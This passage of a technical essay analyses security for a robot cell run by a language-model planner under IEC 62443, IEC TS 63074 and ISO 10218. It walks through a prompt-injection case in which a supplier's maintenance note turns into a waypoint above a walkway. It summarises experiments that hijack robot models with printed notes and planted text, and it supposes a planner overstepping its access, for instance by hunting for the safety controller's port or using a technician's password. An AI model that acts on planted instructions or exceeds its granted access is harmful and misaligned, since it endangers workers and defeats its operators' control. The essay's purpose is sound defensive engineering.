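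Limiting approval to one lift per part still leaves 400 requests a shift, or one every 72 seconds. At ten seconds each, they would take more than an hour of the approver's time. The approver would probably stop looking closely after the first few dozen correct requests. An approver who sees one waypoint at a time also cannot easily tell that the fourth and fifth commands will leave a blank hanging over the walkway and then release it.

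People could approve routes instead. The planner's software would display the whole path, including where the load will pass and where it may pause, and the robot controller would accept that path until the planner proposed a different one. With ten new routes in a shift, an approver could spend three minutes on each, or half an hour in total. The planner would lose some flexibility because it would have to wait for approval before going round an unexpected obstacle.

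CR 2.1 RE 4 does not require the approvers to be people. A second program, or a second account that the planner can use, might satisfy the wording without adding independent judgement. An integrator should therefore require a person to confirm on a device that the planner cannot operate. For a change to the safety settings, the device could be a button beside the safety controller, out of the arm's reach.

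ISA advises against dual approval when someone must respond immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown. Any one person should be able to stop the arm, but restarting it can require approval from two people.

### Cutting off a planner in mid-motion

An operator who notices the planner misbehaving will want to disconnect it at once. Security engineers might also want the robot controller to disconnect it automatically, for example after three refused commands. Both kinds of disconnection have to take account of the IEC 62443 rule that security measures must not impair essential functions, which part 4-2 also applies to components.

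ISA defines essential functions as those required to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment, and gives the control function as an example. Stopping the arm when the scanner detects a person is clearly essential. The planner's status is less clear, but because it chooses every movement in the cell, one could argue that it performs the control function and that a security measure must not shut it out. ISA accepts, in its guidance on remote sessions, that some components may not let anyone end a session that could be part of an essential function. A rule written to protect operators from badly designed security could then keep the planner's access in place.

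An integrator can avoid this conflict by making sure the cell does not depend on the planner. If the robot controller can bring the arm to a safe stop by itself, and an operator can then move it by hand control or run a simple taught program, disconnecting the planner causes a loss of production but not of control. The integrator should record this in the risk assessment so that nobody later classifies the planner's connection as essential.

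Unplugging the network cable stops new commands from reaching the robot controller, but the controller may already hold several waypoints and move the arm through all of them. The controller therefore has to discard any waiting commands as well as refuse new ones.

The controller must then put its outputs into a predetermined state, so deterministic output is useful here. ISA lists four options: remove power, hold the last good value, go to a fixed value, or choose among these according to the current state. If the arm is carrying a blank, removing power from the gripper could drop the load, while holding position keeps it in the air, possibly above the walkway. Choosing according to the current state suits this cell best because the controller can keep the gripper closed while it holds a part and remove power when the gripper is empty. If the arm has stopped above the walkway, a person still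 has to move the load away under manual control before anyone walks beneath it.

The scanner, the emergency-stop buttons and the operator's panel must keep working throughout. According to ISA, authentication should not hamper fast local emergency actions, so nobody should have to log in to stop the arm.

Account lockouts need similar care. From SL 1, components must be able to block any user, including software, after a set number of failed logins. This would slow a planner guessing the safety controller's password. But a planner that repeatedly entered wrong passwords for a technician's account could lock the technician out when the cell needed attention. Rockwell Automation says that essential users must not be locked out and must have continuous physical access to devices. An integrator can limit password guessing and preserve the technician's access by blocking the connection from the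 planner's computer, instead of the account, after repeated failures, and by letting the technician log in at the controller itself.

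## Planners that carry outside content across zone boundaries

Use control limits what the planner's account may do. IEC 62443 also limits who can reach the equipment by dividing a plant into zones and guarding the connections between them. A planner weakens this protection because it turns text and images from less trusted zones into commands in a more trusted one.

### How part 3-2 divides a plant

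Under IEC 62443-3-2, engineers may group assets into zones "based upon risk or other criteria", such as function, location, required access and responsible organisation. Every asset in the system belongs to a zone or a conduit, so engineers cannot leave the planner's computer out of the zone and conduit drawing.

Bhole, in *Adapting the IEC 62443 Standard for Representation in JSON*, has put the series into a public dataset, including the clauses on how to draw the zones. Part 3-2 provides for five separations:

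- control systems from business systems
- safety-related equipment from other equipment
- temporarily connected devices, such as a service laptop, from permanent ones
- wireless devices from wired ones
- devices that connect through external networks from the rest of the system

An external network is one that is connected to the system but not part of it. Separating devices that use such networks is a recommendation, written mainly for remote maintenance and reporting.

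On this basis, the example cell and its surroundings have six zones:

- *Safety zone:* the safety controller, laser scanner, speed sensors, door switch and emergency-stop buttons
- *Control zone:* the robot controller, the milling machine's control and the operator's panel
- *Planner zone:* the industrial computer and its cameras
- *Service zone:* the technicians' laptops, connected only during visits
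- *Factory zone:* the production software, which holds the work orders and maintenance notes
- *Cloud zone:* the remote computers that run the vision-language model

Beyond these lies the business network, with a web portal where suppliers file their service reports.

The planner zone has conduits to the factory, cloud and control zones. The safety zone has one conduit to the control zone, which the safety controller uses to stop the arm, and one to the service zone for configuration. The drawing shows no conduit between the planner and the safety controller. But if the controller's configuration port is actually on the planner's network, the combined zone counts as safety-related, and the planner's computer needs the same protection as the safety controller.

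### What the boundary requirements check

Part 3-3 protects zone boundaries mainly through its fifth foundational requirement, restricted data flow.

| Requirement | From SL 1 | Added at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| SR 5.1 Network segmentation | Separate control networks logically from other networks | Physical separation (SL 2), network services that work without outside networks (SL 3), isolation of critical control networks (SL 4) |
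| SR 5.2 Zone boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the boundary | Refuse all traffic except listed exceptions (SL 2), cut off all outside communication on demand, or if the boundary device fails (SL 3) |
| SR 5.3 Person-to-person communication | Block incoming messages such as email from outside | Block such messages in both directions (SL 3) |
| SR 5.4 Application partitioning | Keep data, applications and services apart according to how critical they are | – |

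Engineers often call the SL 2 addition to boundary protection "deny by default". A cell can lack this requirement even if some of its other targets are higher. One sample target vector in IEC's overview, (2,2,2,0,1,1,0), sets restricted data flow at SL 1, so a firewall in that zone could allow any traffic it isn't configured to block.

Part 4-2, which covers single components, assigns most of these requirements to network equipment. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a table from an open-source project for industrial Linux systems, lists boundary protection, deny by default and the message restriction as requirements for network devices. Segmentation and application partitioning apply to components in general. A supplier of planner software can therefore meet part 4-2 without providing any boundary protection, even though in practice the planner determines which content from one zone affects another.

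The restriction on person-to-person messages comes closest to regulating content. It blocks email and social media, which people use mostly for private purposes and which bring risks unrelated to running the plant. It does not apply to a maintenance note in the production software, because the note is a business record. The difference is slight for a language model, which in both cases receives free text written by someone outside the plant.

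### A maintenance note becomes a motion command

Suppose that an outside firm changes a coolant filter in the milling machine and files a service report. One sentence in the report asks whoever loads the machine to hold each blank at a certain spot until the machine is ready. The spot is above the worker's walkway. An attacker who has stolen the firm's portal account may have written the sentence, or an honest technician may have chosen a bad spot. The report then travels as follows:

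1. *Into the business network.* The portal authenticates the firm's account and scans the report for malicious code. The report is plain text, so the scan finds nothing.
2. *Into the factory zone.* The production software copies the report into the machine's maintenance record. The firewall lets the transfer through because the integrator listed it as an exception.
3. *Into the planner zone.* Before the next job, the planner requests the record over a permitted channel. A cryptographic check confirms that nobody has changed the text on the way.
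4. *To the cloud and back.* The planner software adds the record to its prompt and sends it, encrypted, to the one outside address it may contact. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and returns a plan with the spot as a waypoint.
5. *Into the control zone.* The planner sends the waypoint to the robot controller, which verifies the account, the role and the arm's reach. The arm moves the blank above the walkway.

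Every check worked as intended, but none examined what the sentence meant. The boundary devices confirmed that each message had the correct address, protocol, sender and format, and the integrity check ensured that the sentence arrived intact. In the fourth step the sentence became a coordinate, which the robot controller could not trace to the supplier.

The firewall would have blocked the same motion command if someone had sent it from the supplier portal. The zone drawing shows no connection between the portal and the robot controller, but anyone who can fill in a form on the portal can influence where the arm goes through the planner. Engineers who look only for network connections will miss this route.

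The definitions in IEC 62443-3-2 are broad enough to include outside content that a planner carries across a zone boundary. A threat vector is the "path or means by which a threat source can gain access to an asset", and a maintenance note can be one. The definition of a threat source also covers a situation that can accidentally exploit a vulnerability, so a sentence written by an honest technician belongs in the threat list too. On the data-flow diagrams that they may use to describe the system, engineers could mark every source of text or images that reaches the planner's prompt, and assess each source as if it had a direct connection to the robot controller.

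The cameras are harder to place on a zone diagram. They are in the planner zone but capture content from outside it, and a firewall cannot filter what they capture. The pallet labels come from the steel supplier, and any visitor could tape a sheet of paper to the machine.

Disconnecting the cell may also come too late to block a harmful note. If operators cut all outside communication, as the SL 3 requirement allows, new notes stop arriving and the planner can't reach a cloud model. But a planner with a local model would keep working, and any harmful note it had already stored would still be in its input.

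### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no access to the billing records gave that file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler overwrote the file, using the permission it had been given for keeping statistics to do something the user wasn't allowed to do.

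A planner that acts on the supplier's sentence is a confused deputy. The integrator gave it authority over the arm so that it could carry out the factory's work orders, and it uses that authority for the author of a service report. Authorising the planner more carefully as a software user does not remove the confusion, because the planner really does hold the permission. (Whether machinery law would treat the sentence as a third party's attempt to tamper is a separate question.)

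Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request. Whoever names a file must also supply the right to use it, so a user without access to the billing records could not direct the compiler to them. Under the same rule, a command in the cell that came from the supplier's note would have only the supplier's rights, which include none over the arm.

The compiler received the file name as a separate input and could have checked it against the user's permissions. This kind of check is much harder with a language model, which processes the operator's order, the maintenance record and the image together. Nobody can reliably trace a waypoint back to particular words, so the only safe assumption is that any part of the prompt may have influenced any part of the plan. The plan as a whole would then deserve no more authority than the least trusted text in the prompt.

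### Experiments with signs, speech and text

Early attacks on robots that use language models mostly went through the operator's channel. RoboPAIR, from 2024, automatically generated commands that led such robots to do harmful things, so the attacker needed access to that channel. More recent experiments test attackers who can only place content where the robot will read it.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, took overhead photographs of a robot's workspace containing plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They gave the photographs to three vision-language models and told them to put fruit in the blue basket. Each model had to reply with an item, one of the three baskets and a list of steps. Twenty of the notes contained text meant to change the result, and another was a harmless greeting. An attack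 succeeded if the model chose what the note's author wanted.

| Operator's command | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Names the item and the basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| States the whole sorting rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |
| All commands | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

In this experiment, all three models were most vulnerable to stray notes when the command stated the whole rule, although an integrator might expect a fuller command to reduce the risk. Notes that claimed some official authority worked on all three.

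In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. An investigator with a record of these explanations could often find the cause, and a monitoring program could hold back plans that refer to text in the scene. When the models resisted, Gemini usually rejected the note explicitly, whereas GPT-4o tended to overlook it. That is an unreliable defence, because a later model with better vision might read the note.

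These percentages are a rough guide to the risk in a factory. No robot moved, and a successful attack would only have put a piece of plastic in the wrong basket. Models might refuse more often if the result were plainly dangerous. All three models are also well behind the current frontier. The experiment had 5,670 trials, including 1,800 attack trials per model. The researchers ran each combination ten times with randomness set to a minimum, so those 1,800 trials cover only 180 distinct situations. The low randomness also means that a note that works once on a given scene will probably work again. An attacker who can try several notes needs only one that succeeds, so even Qwen's 5% is not reassuring.

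Text can also spread from one robot to another. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied a team of simulated kitchen robots that share a planning system run with GPT-4o-mini. Hostile text was inserted either into the task instruction or into a robot's observations, as if its camera had read a sign. The assumed attacker knew the robots' names and could see the kitchen, but knew nothing about the prompts. The attacker's goals ranged from breaking two objects to a chain of four dependent actions that ended with a knife inside a closed microwave.

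Both routes could produce hostile actions, and the robots completed less of their assigned work. Text aimed at one robot affected others because the system put every robot's observations into a single prompt. Each attack condition ran only five times, so the results are point estimates. They are also an upper bound for signs, because the text reached the model without the errors a camera would introduce.

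A factory might use one planner for several cells to save money. Even if engineers put each cell in its own zone, with no conduit between them, the planner's shared prompt would still connect them. A note about the milling machine in one cell could then change the arm's movements in another.

Researchers have also tried injection through other sensors. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists RIPA, an attack on robots that run ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Researchers tested RIPA on an experimental ROS 2 system, with injection through text in view, speech and data from a laser range sensor. The survey also lists attacks on navigation agents and in three-dimensional environments, which researchers tested mostly in simulation. Samarakoon and colleagues describe CHAI, a 2025 attack that used computer-optimised signs against models for driving,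 navigation and drones.

None of these experiments used a maintenance record in a working factory. Instructions in a record might succeed more often than instructions on a sign, because the model receives the record as clean text but has to read the sign from a photograph. Newer models may be better at ignoring both.

### Responses and their costs

An integrator can filter what enters the planner or restrict what leaves it. Of the two, only restricting the output also helps if the planner makes a mistake or pursues an unauthorised goal of its own.

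| Response | Effect on the supplier's sentence | Effect on an unauthorised goal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the planner as part of the least trusted zone it reads from | The control zone checks the resulting command as if a stranger had sent it | The same | More checks and approvals in the control zone |
| Let data flow only out of the cell | No command can return | The same | The planner can only advise |
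| Accept only a fixed set of commands | It can cause a wrong choice from the set | Limits the planner to the set | Less flexibility |
| Use separate models for reading and commanding | It can change only the fields of a form | None | Information that does not fit the form is lost |
| Remove text from camera images | None, but it blocks signs | None | The planner cannot read labels |

#### The least trusted zone

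Because of the confused-deputy problem, the planner should be treated as part of the least trusted zone. If it reads supplier reports, the robot controller should handle its commands as if they came from the supplier portal. From SL 2 up, Part 3-3 already requires the control system to be able to refuse access through untrusted networks unless someone in an assigned role has approved it. Under deny by default, the integrator would also have to list the commands that the cell would accept from an untrusted source. Stacking a finished part on the table might be on that list, but moving a blank to any point within the robot's reach would not.

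Putting the planner in a less trusted zone takes a different zone drawing and stricter checks, but no new technology. However, the control zone then has to do what the integrator had trusted the planner to do, such as keeping loads away from the walkway. Cleaning up the notes is also unlikely to justify moving the planner back to a more trusted zone, because as long as it has a camera, anyone who can place a label in view can send it a message.

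#### One-way flow and the agencies' guidance

In their December 2025 guide, CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting access back in. For data going to a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are holding areas where staff can check what passes through. This suits a model that predicts when a generator will fail, because technicians act on the prediction. A planner has to send commands back to the cell, so it could not work over a link that only carries data out. A one-way link from the factory zone into the planner zone would stop data leaking back, but it would still let the supplier's sentence in.

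A staging buffer could also work in the other direction, holding the cloud model's plan for the next hour or the next pallet until a person released it. Like approving whole routes, this would suit plans that change a few times a shift, but not corrections during a movement.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The integrator could claim to follow this advice, since the safety controller decides when to stop the arm. But the planner's choice to hold a 12-kilogram blank above a walkway affects the worker's safety just as much. The agencies use "safety" to mean only functional safety, so it is unclear whether they would count that choice as a safety decision.

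The guide covers prompt injection briefly, naming it as a risk specific to AI and referring readers to general measures for secure development, integration and testing. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and their own guidance is voluntary. Some of their advice fits the cell well. They suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without a continuous internet connection, making sure the operator can switch AI features off, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual work. Running the model on site would remove the conduit to the cloud but not the conduit that carries the maintenance notes.

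#### A fixed set of commands

The integrator could limit the planner to a few commands, such as "load", "unload" and "inspect", each with a part number and a location from a list. The robot controller would choose a tested route for each command. The planner could then no longer send a waypoint above the walkway, so the supplier's sentence could not lead it to send one.

In the basket experiment, the models could name only three baskets, but attacks still succeeded in up to 41.2% of trials for one model and command, because the wrong basket was also a valid answer. A fixed set of commands restricts attacks to results that the integrator has examined in advance, but it does not make them fail more often. Every command in the set therefore has to be tolerable at any moment. "Unload", for example, must be harmless while someone is reaching into the machine.

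In the simulated kitchen, hostile actions also got through, even though a separate program translated the model's free text into the simulator's fixed commands. Nagaraja and colleagues counted attempted and completed actions separately to see whether this translation acted as an accidental defence.

With fixed commands, an engineer has to add and test a route whenever the layout changes, which makes the planner less flexible. A factory with long production runs would lose little, but in one that makes a different part every day, the planner might no longer pay for itself.

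#### Separate models for reading and commanding

Another design uses two models. One reads the maintenance notes and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the machine number, a fault code and the time the machine will be available again. The other plans the work from the form and never receives the original text. A hostile sentence could still cause the reading model to report a working machine as broken, and the factory would lose production, but the form has no field for passing a waypoint to the planner. Application partitioning, which part 3-3 includes from SL 1, gives the integrator a reason to keep the two models apart, because the planner controls a machine and the reading model only processes records.

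The available evidence for this design is indirect. In the kitchen simulation, giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the attackers' success but did not eliminate it. The calls separated the robots from one another, but each call still combined untrusted observations with the power to act. Separating reading from commanding should work better, provided that ordinary software enforces the form. If the reading model could add a "remarks" field, the supplier's sentence could get through in that field.

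For signs, Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler defences. Removing text from the images before the model received them was 100% effective. A two-stage verification was 85–100% effective and a warning in the prompt was 75–100% effective, depending on the model. The defences did not harm performance on the sorting task, but they could reduce it on tasks that require reading labels. In the example cell, a barcode scanner could supply part numbers in a fixed format, so the integrator could remove all other text from the images.

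A second model that verifies plans is less independent if it reads the same prompt as the planner. In the kitchen system, the model that judged whether a task was finished shared its context with the models that planned and acted. The researchers therefore measured success with a separate program that read the simulator's actual state. In the cell, an equivalent check would use the arm's measured position and a load sensor.

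Forms also create a safety risk. If a technician writes that a gripper pad is loose and could drop a heavy blank, but the form has no field for this, the planner will keep lifting blanks at full speed. Somebody at the factory would still have to read the notes and have the authority to take the cell out of service.

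## Where IEC TS 63074 and ISO 10218 expect an attack to enter

Robot integrators work mostly from machinery-safety standards, and some will read IEC 62443 only if one of those standards refers them to it. Two documents may do so: IEC TS 63074, which covers attacks that could disable a machine's safety functions, and ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which has had cybersecurity clauses since 2025. Both seem to have been written with an attacker in mind who still has to find a way in. The planner in the example cell is inside from the start, but one phrase in IEC TS 63074 is broad enough to cover it.

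### What IEC TS 63074 takes from IEC 62443

IEC published TS 63074 in February 2023 to identify the parts of IEC 62443 that are relevant to a machine's safety-related control system. Engineers use it to assess whether a security breach could leave the machine unable to keep operating safely. In the example cell, an intruder could cause this by shortening the minimum distance to people. Copying camera images would not affect safe operation, so IEC 62443 alone covers that breach.

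IEC TS 63074 is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It replaced a 2019 technical report and mainly added a clause on protecting safety functions against corruption, such as unwanted changes to software or data. CENELEC adopted it unchanged for Europe in 2024.

The specification follows the seven foundational requirements of IEC 62443 and covers how each could affect the safety controller. It also prohibits security measures from adversely affecting a safety function. For example, if encryption delayed the laser scanner's signal, the arm would travel further before stopping, so the integrator would have to investigate the delay before using encryption there.

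IEC excludes three subjects, and a planner is relevant to all of them:

- *Parts of the control system without a safety function.* IEC notes that attacks on these parts can affect productivity, performance or quality, and refers readers to IEC 62443. The robot controller in the example cell is such a part.
- *Physical manipulation.* This covers deliberate rewiring, exchanged components and physical bypasses. For foreseeable misuse, IEC points to other machinery standards, including the one on interlocked guards. Engineers usually think here of a worker who defeats a door switch to save time, but a planner could use the arm to knock the scanner out of alignment.
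- *IT products, and the design of devices inside the safety-related control system.* The cloud model is arguably an IT product, so the specification sets no security requirements for it.

IEC TS 63074 leaves the largest gap by excluding parts without a safety function. The planner can drop a blank on the worker without any safety function failing, and an engineer who kept strictly to the specification's scope would not have to consider this.

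### Routes to the safety controller

IEC charges for the full specification, but the free preview lists the headings of clause 6.3, which covers countermeasures against corruption. Five of these headings name a route an attacker might take. The middle column below is an inference from the headings.

| Heading in clause 6.3 | Likely attacker | The planner in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture (6.3.4) | An intruder who crosses over from the office network | Already on a network that may include the safety controller's configuration port |
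| Portable devices (6.3.5) | Someone whose malware travels on a technician's laptop or USB stick | Could leave a file on the industrial computer for a technician's laptop to pick up |
| Wireless communication (6.3.6) | Someone with a radio near the plant | Has no wireless link in this cell |
| Remote access (6.3.7) | An intruder who takes over a supplier's service connection | Has its own standing link to the cloud |
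| Direct physical connection (6.3.8) | Someone who plugs a device into a port | Has a network cable that the integrator connected |

The remaining headings cover multi-factor authentication and potential sources of threats. A diagram in an annex shows a safety-related device and possible ways to access it. The list of abbreviations includes USB, SD cards and JTAG, a connection for testing circuit boards, which suggests that IEC considered access down to the circuit board.

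The planner is already inside, so the list is more useful if engineers start from the industrial computer and check whether the planner could use each route to reach the safety controller. Network architecture matters most in this cell because a shared network would let the planner reach the configuration port without anyone's help. The portable-device route requires a technician to carry the file, as contractors carried Stuxnet into Natanz.

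### The threat model

IEC includes in its scope the definition of typical use cases and a threat model to match. Engineers describe how the machine is meant to work, then look for the ways someone could abuse that arrangement. A note takes over a list of contents for such a model from part 4-1 of IEC 62443, which covers how suppliers develop secure products. Several entries on the list apply directly to the planner:

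- The *flow of information* runs from the maintenance notes through the planner's prompt to the cloud and back to the robot controller.
- The *data stores* include the maintenance record.
- The *interacting external entities* include the cloud model.
- The *external dependencies* include third-party code that the supplier has linked into its application. This fits a model on the industrial computer better than one that runs in the cloud.
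- The *trust boundaries* separate components that engineers trust from those that they do not.

The result depends heavily on the trust boundaries, which IEC lets the engineer choose. An engineer who draws one boundary around the whole machine puts the planner on the trusted side, next to the safety controller, and will look for threats only where something crosses that boundary. If the engineer draws another boundary around the industrial computer, every command and login attempt from the planner crosses it and needs a check.

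The vulnerability assessment is stricter because IEC makes it mandatory. It requires a description of the devices it covers, and IEC's examples are a mobile panel "or any other device connected to the safety-related control system". If the safety controller's configuration port is on the planner's network, the industrial computer clearly belongs in this description. If the planner can reach only the robot controller, which is connected to the safety controller, an engineer who reads the wording literally might leave the planner out.

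IEC also notes that a vulnerability can result from an intentional design choice. The planner's account on the robot controller is a vulnerability of this kind, so a search for software flaws and missing updates would not find it.

IEC mentions adding a safety function, such as one that monitors limit values, as a possible response. The safety controller could enforce the rule against carrying loads above the walkway, but the load sensor and position monitoring would then have to be dependable enough for a safety function.

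### Two readings of "other parts of the machine"

IEC TS 63074 covers weaknesses that a threat can exploit "either directly or indirectly through the other parts of the machine". The planner is one of those parts. The specification defines a machine control system as one that responds to signals, including data, from the machine, the process or an operator and produces outputs that make the machine operate as desired. The open question is whether the planner can be the threat itself or only the part that a threat passes through.

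On a narrow reading, the planner is only a route for an attack. The threat in IEC's sentence exploits a weakness of the safety controller, and the other parts of the machine connect the threat to the controller. Prompt injection through the maintenance log fits this reading exactly. The rest of the document gives it some support. IEC focuses on "intentional malicious actions", which are hard to attribute to a planner that shortens a protective distance to meet a production target. IEC also defines a threat by its effects through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of data, or denial of service, and much of what a planner does involves none of these.

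Other passages support the broad reading. In the introduction, IEC writes that threats to a safety function may be "internal or external". The definition of a threat refers to a circumstance or event and mentions no person or motive. The definition of security, taken from IEC 62443-1-1, covers unauthorised systems as well as unauthorised people. If the planner used a technician's password to change a safety setting, that would count as unauthorised access even though the planner has a valid account elsewhere in the cell.

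The word "malicious" is the main obstacle to the broad reading, but IEC describes malicious actions only as its focus. It explicitly excludes physical manipulation, but does not exclude software inside the machine or harmful acts without malice. The broad reading is therefore tenable, though an integrator could also adopt the narrow one without violating the text.

The choice of reading affects what the integrator builds. Suppose the integrator filters the maintenance notes so thoroughly that no outsider can get an instruction into the planner's prompt. On the narrow reading, the indirect route is then much less dangerous, and the integrator might leave the configuration port on the shared network. On the broad reading, the integrator still has to move the port or fit a key switch, because the filter does not stop the planner from searching for the port on its own.

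### The cybersecurity clauses of ISO 10218

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), usually called ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 is for robot makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 is for the integrators who complete it. The 2025 editions of both parts added cybersecurity requirements.

| Clause | Subject | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, 5.1.16 | Cybersecurity in the robot's design | Robot maker |
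| Part 1, 7.5.11 | Cybersecurity in the robot's instruction handbook | Robot maker |
| Part 2, 5.2.16 | Cybersecurity in the design of the robot application | Integrator |
| Part 2, 7.5.23 | Cybersecurity in the instruction handbook for the application | Integrator |
| Part 2, 7.5.11 | Remote interventions, in the same handbook | Integrator |

The public previews give these headings but not the clauses' wording. The design clause for integrators can't be long, because it shares a page with the start of several other clauses in a document of more than 220 pages. A committee member who works for the chip maker Analog Devices says in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to IEC TS 63074, which defers to IEC 62443. He would have liked more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443, but acknowledges that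 people disagree about whether a safety standard should cover cybersecurity at all.

By this account, the robot maker must assess risks to the arm and its controller, and the integrator must assess risks to the whole application. Each must then pass on security information in a handbook. Part 1 covers cybersecurity only where it applies to robot safety, and Part 2 covers it "to the extent that it applies".

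The committee was far more exact about random failures than about attacks. The 2011 edition required redundancy by default. After years of debate, the committee replaced this with a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. The committee member's account mentions no comparable figure or security level for resistance to attack. An integrator can therefore document precisely how rarely the speed limit will fail by itself, but has no agreed measure of how hard it would be for a planner to change it.

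The 2025 edition also contains the standard's first requirements for sending safety data over a network. ELE Times reports that they focus on the "black channel" approach, in which the safety devices at each end check the messages and do not rely on the network between them. These checks are good at catching lost, delayed or garbled messages. They would not stop a planner that logged in to the safety controller and changed a limit, because every later message could pass the checks and still apply the wrong limit.

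Other clauses may restrain a planner more than those on cybersecurity. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with just a few in 2011. One is single-point-of-control (clause 5.5.1), which normally lets only one source at a time start the robot. While a technician holds the teach pendant, the planner should be unable to start the arm. Both parts also have a clause on setting the parameters of safety functions (5.3.5 in Part 1 and 5.5.5 in Part 2), and the planner must not have access to those parameters.

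ISO is preparing a technical report, TR 20218-3, on how to use Part 2. It reached the committee-draft stage in March 2026, and the committee member expects it to expand on the limited cybersecurity text. As a technical report, it can advise integrators but will not add requirements.

In North America, ISO 10218 applies through national versions. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025) identifies ANSI/RIA R15.06 as the American adoption and CAN/CSA-Z434 as the Canadian one. The Canadian edition it names dates from 2014, so it is based on the 2011 ISO text, which predates the cybersecurity clauses. A factory that orders a cell "to R15.06" or "to Z434" should state the edition in the contract. Otherwise the integrator might fill the order with a cell that nobody has assessed for cybersecurity.

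Many planners will be added to existing robot cells. In *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor maker SICK, an expert says integrators should treat the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 as the state of the art when they modify or extend older systems, many of which fall short on cybersecurity. Connecting a planner to an older robot would be one such modification.

### Following the references to IEC 62443

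ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074, which refers to IEC 62443, but these references don't make IEC 62443 binding. Standards bodies distinguish normative references, whose content counts as part of the requirements, from documents mentioned for information. ISO lists neither IEC TS 63074 nor IEC 62443 among the normative references of ISO 10218. The only normative reference in IEC TS 63074 is IEC 62061, which covers functional safety. To meet the requirements of both ISO 10218 and IEC TS 63074, an integrator must therefore apply IEC 62061 but can treat all of IEC 62443 as background reading.

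How much an integrator learns about the planner depends on how far along the chain they read.

| Last document read | What it offers for assessing the planner | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2 | A required risk assessment, and a view of hazards that includes falling loads | An account of how an attack could reach the safety controller |
| IEC TS 63074 | Routes of attack, a threat model, and threats that may be internal | Harm done without disabling a safety function, and a description of an inside attack |
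| IEC 62443 | Threat sources with their capabilities, and limits on what software users may do | A duty under ISO 10218 to apply any of it |

The security analysis excludes the falling blank at the first step, although Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers it as an ordinary hazard. The European edition maps the legal requirement on falling or ejected objects to clause 5.9.1, which covers grippers and other end-of-arm tools. The integrator has to consider how a load could fall, whatever the cause. But when applying IEC TS 63074 for security, the integrator considers only whether someone could disable a safety function. The safety engineer may assume that the gripper opens only through a fault or a programming mistake, while the security engineer leaves the gripper out because it has no safety function, so neither would consider a planner that opens it at the worst moment.

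IEC TS 63074 omits the description of an inside attack for a smaller reason. It takes its definition of "attack" from part 3-3 of IEC 62443 and removes the notes. It also leaves out part 1-1's note on inside attacks, which fits a planner well, so integrators will see that note only if they read part 1-1.

IEC notes that people qualified to do safety work are not necessarily qualified to do security work, or vice versa, and recommends that the two groups exchange information. For the example cell, they could start with a joint list of every command the planner can give, and mark each one that could injure someone even with all safety functions working.

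### Three firms and one planner

In the example cell, one company sells the arm and its controller, an integrator adds the planner, and a third company runs the cloud model. Under ISO 10218 and IEC TS 63074, the integrator must assess the planner. IEC defines the integrator as the entity responsible for the safety strategy, including the control interfaces and interconnections of the control system. The planner's cable to the robot controller is such an interconnection. Part 2 of ISO 10218 also covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, whereas the 2020 draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), referred to misuse that the manufacturer could foresee. If a planner's unauthorised acts count as misuse, an integrator would find it hard to call them unforeseeable after the published incidents of 2026.

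The robot maker's share is smaller but important. ISO's *Robotics* counts the robot's controller and the means of programming it, "including any communications interface", as part of the robot. The robot maker therefore has to assess the interface that the planner will use, even without knowing that a planner will use it. Its handbook would help most if it listed every command the interface accepts and stated whether any network service can change a safety setting, because the integrator can't easily find this out by testing.

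Neither IEC TS 63074 nor ISO 10218 defines a role or task for the company that runs the model. ISO 10218 addresses robot manufacturers, integrators, and health and safety bodies. It lists users and service providers among others it can affect, and gives a maintenance firm as an example of a service provider. The annex on information exchange in IEC TS 63074 covers device suppliers, machine manufacturers, integrators and users. A model provider could be considered a kind of supplier, but it delivers no device.

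The 2020 draft of Part 2 would have been more helpful here. In its introduction, ISO warned that several parties might share responsibility for one requirement, and that any requirement could apply to readers even if the text did not assign it to them. The introduction to the published standard omits this warning and says only that a safe robot cell depends on cooperation among the various parties, including suppliers.

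Responsibility moves if the firms divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | Who has to assess the planner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The robot maker sells the arm with a planner built in | The robot maker, then the integrator for the finished cell | The planner is arguably a means of programming the robot |
| The integrator adds the planner | The integrator | It is responsible for the interconnections |
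| The factory adds a planner to an existing cell | The factory | A user can also take on the role of integrator |
| The model provider replaces the model in a running cell | Unclear, but the factory is best placed to call for it | Neither document assigns the task |

The first arrangement is becoming realistic, since Yaskawa already sells a controller with an AI computer in the cabinet. But customers write the applications for that computer, so if a factory wrote its own planner, the third arrangement would also apply on the same hardware.

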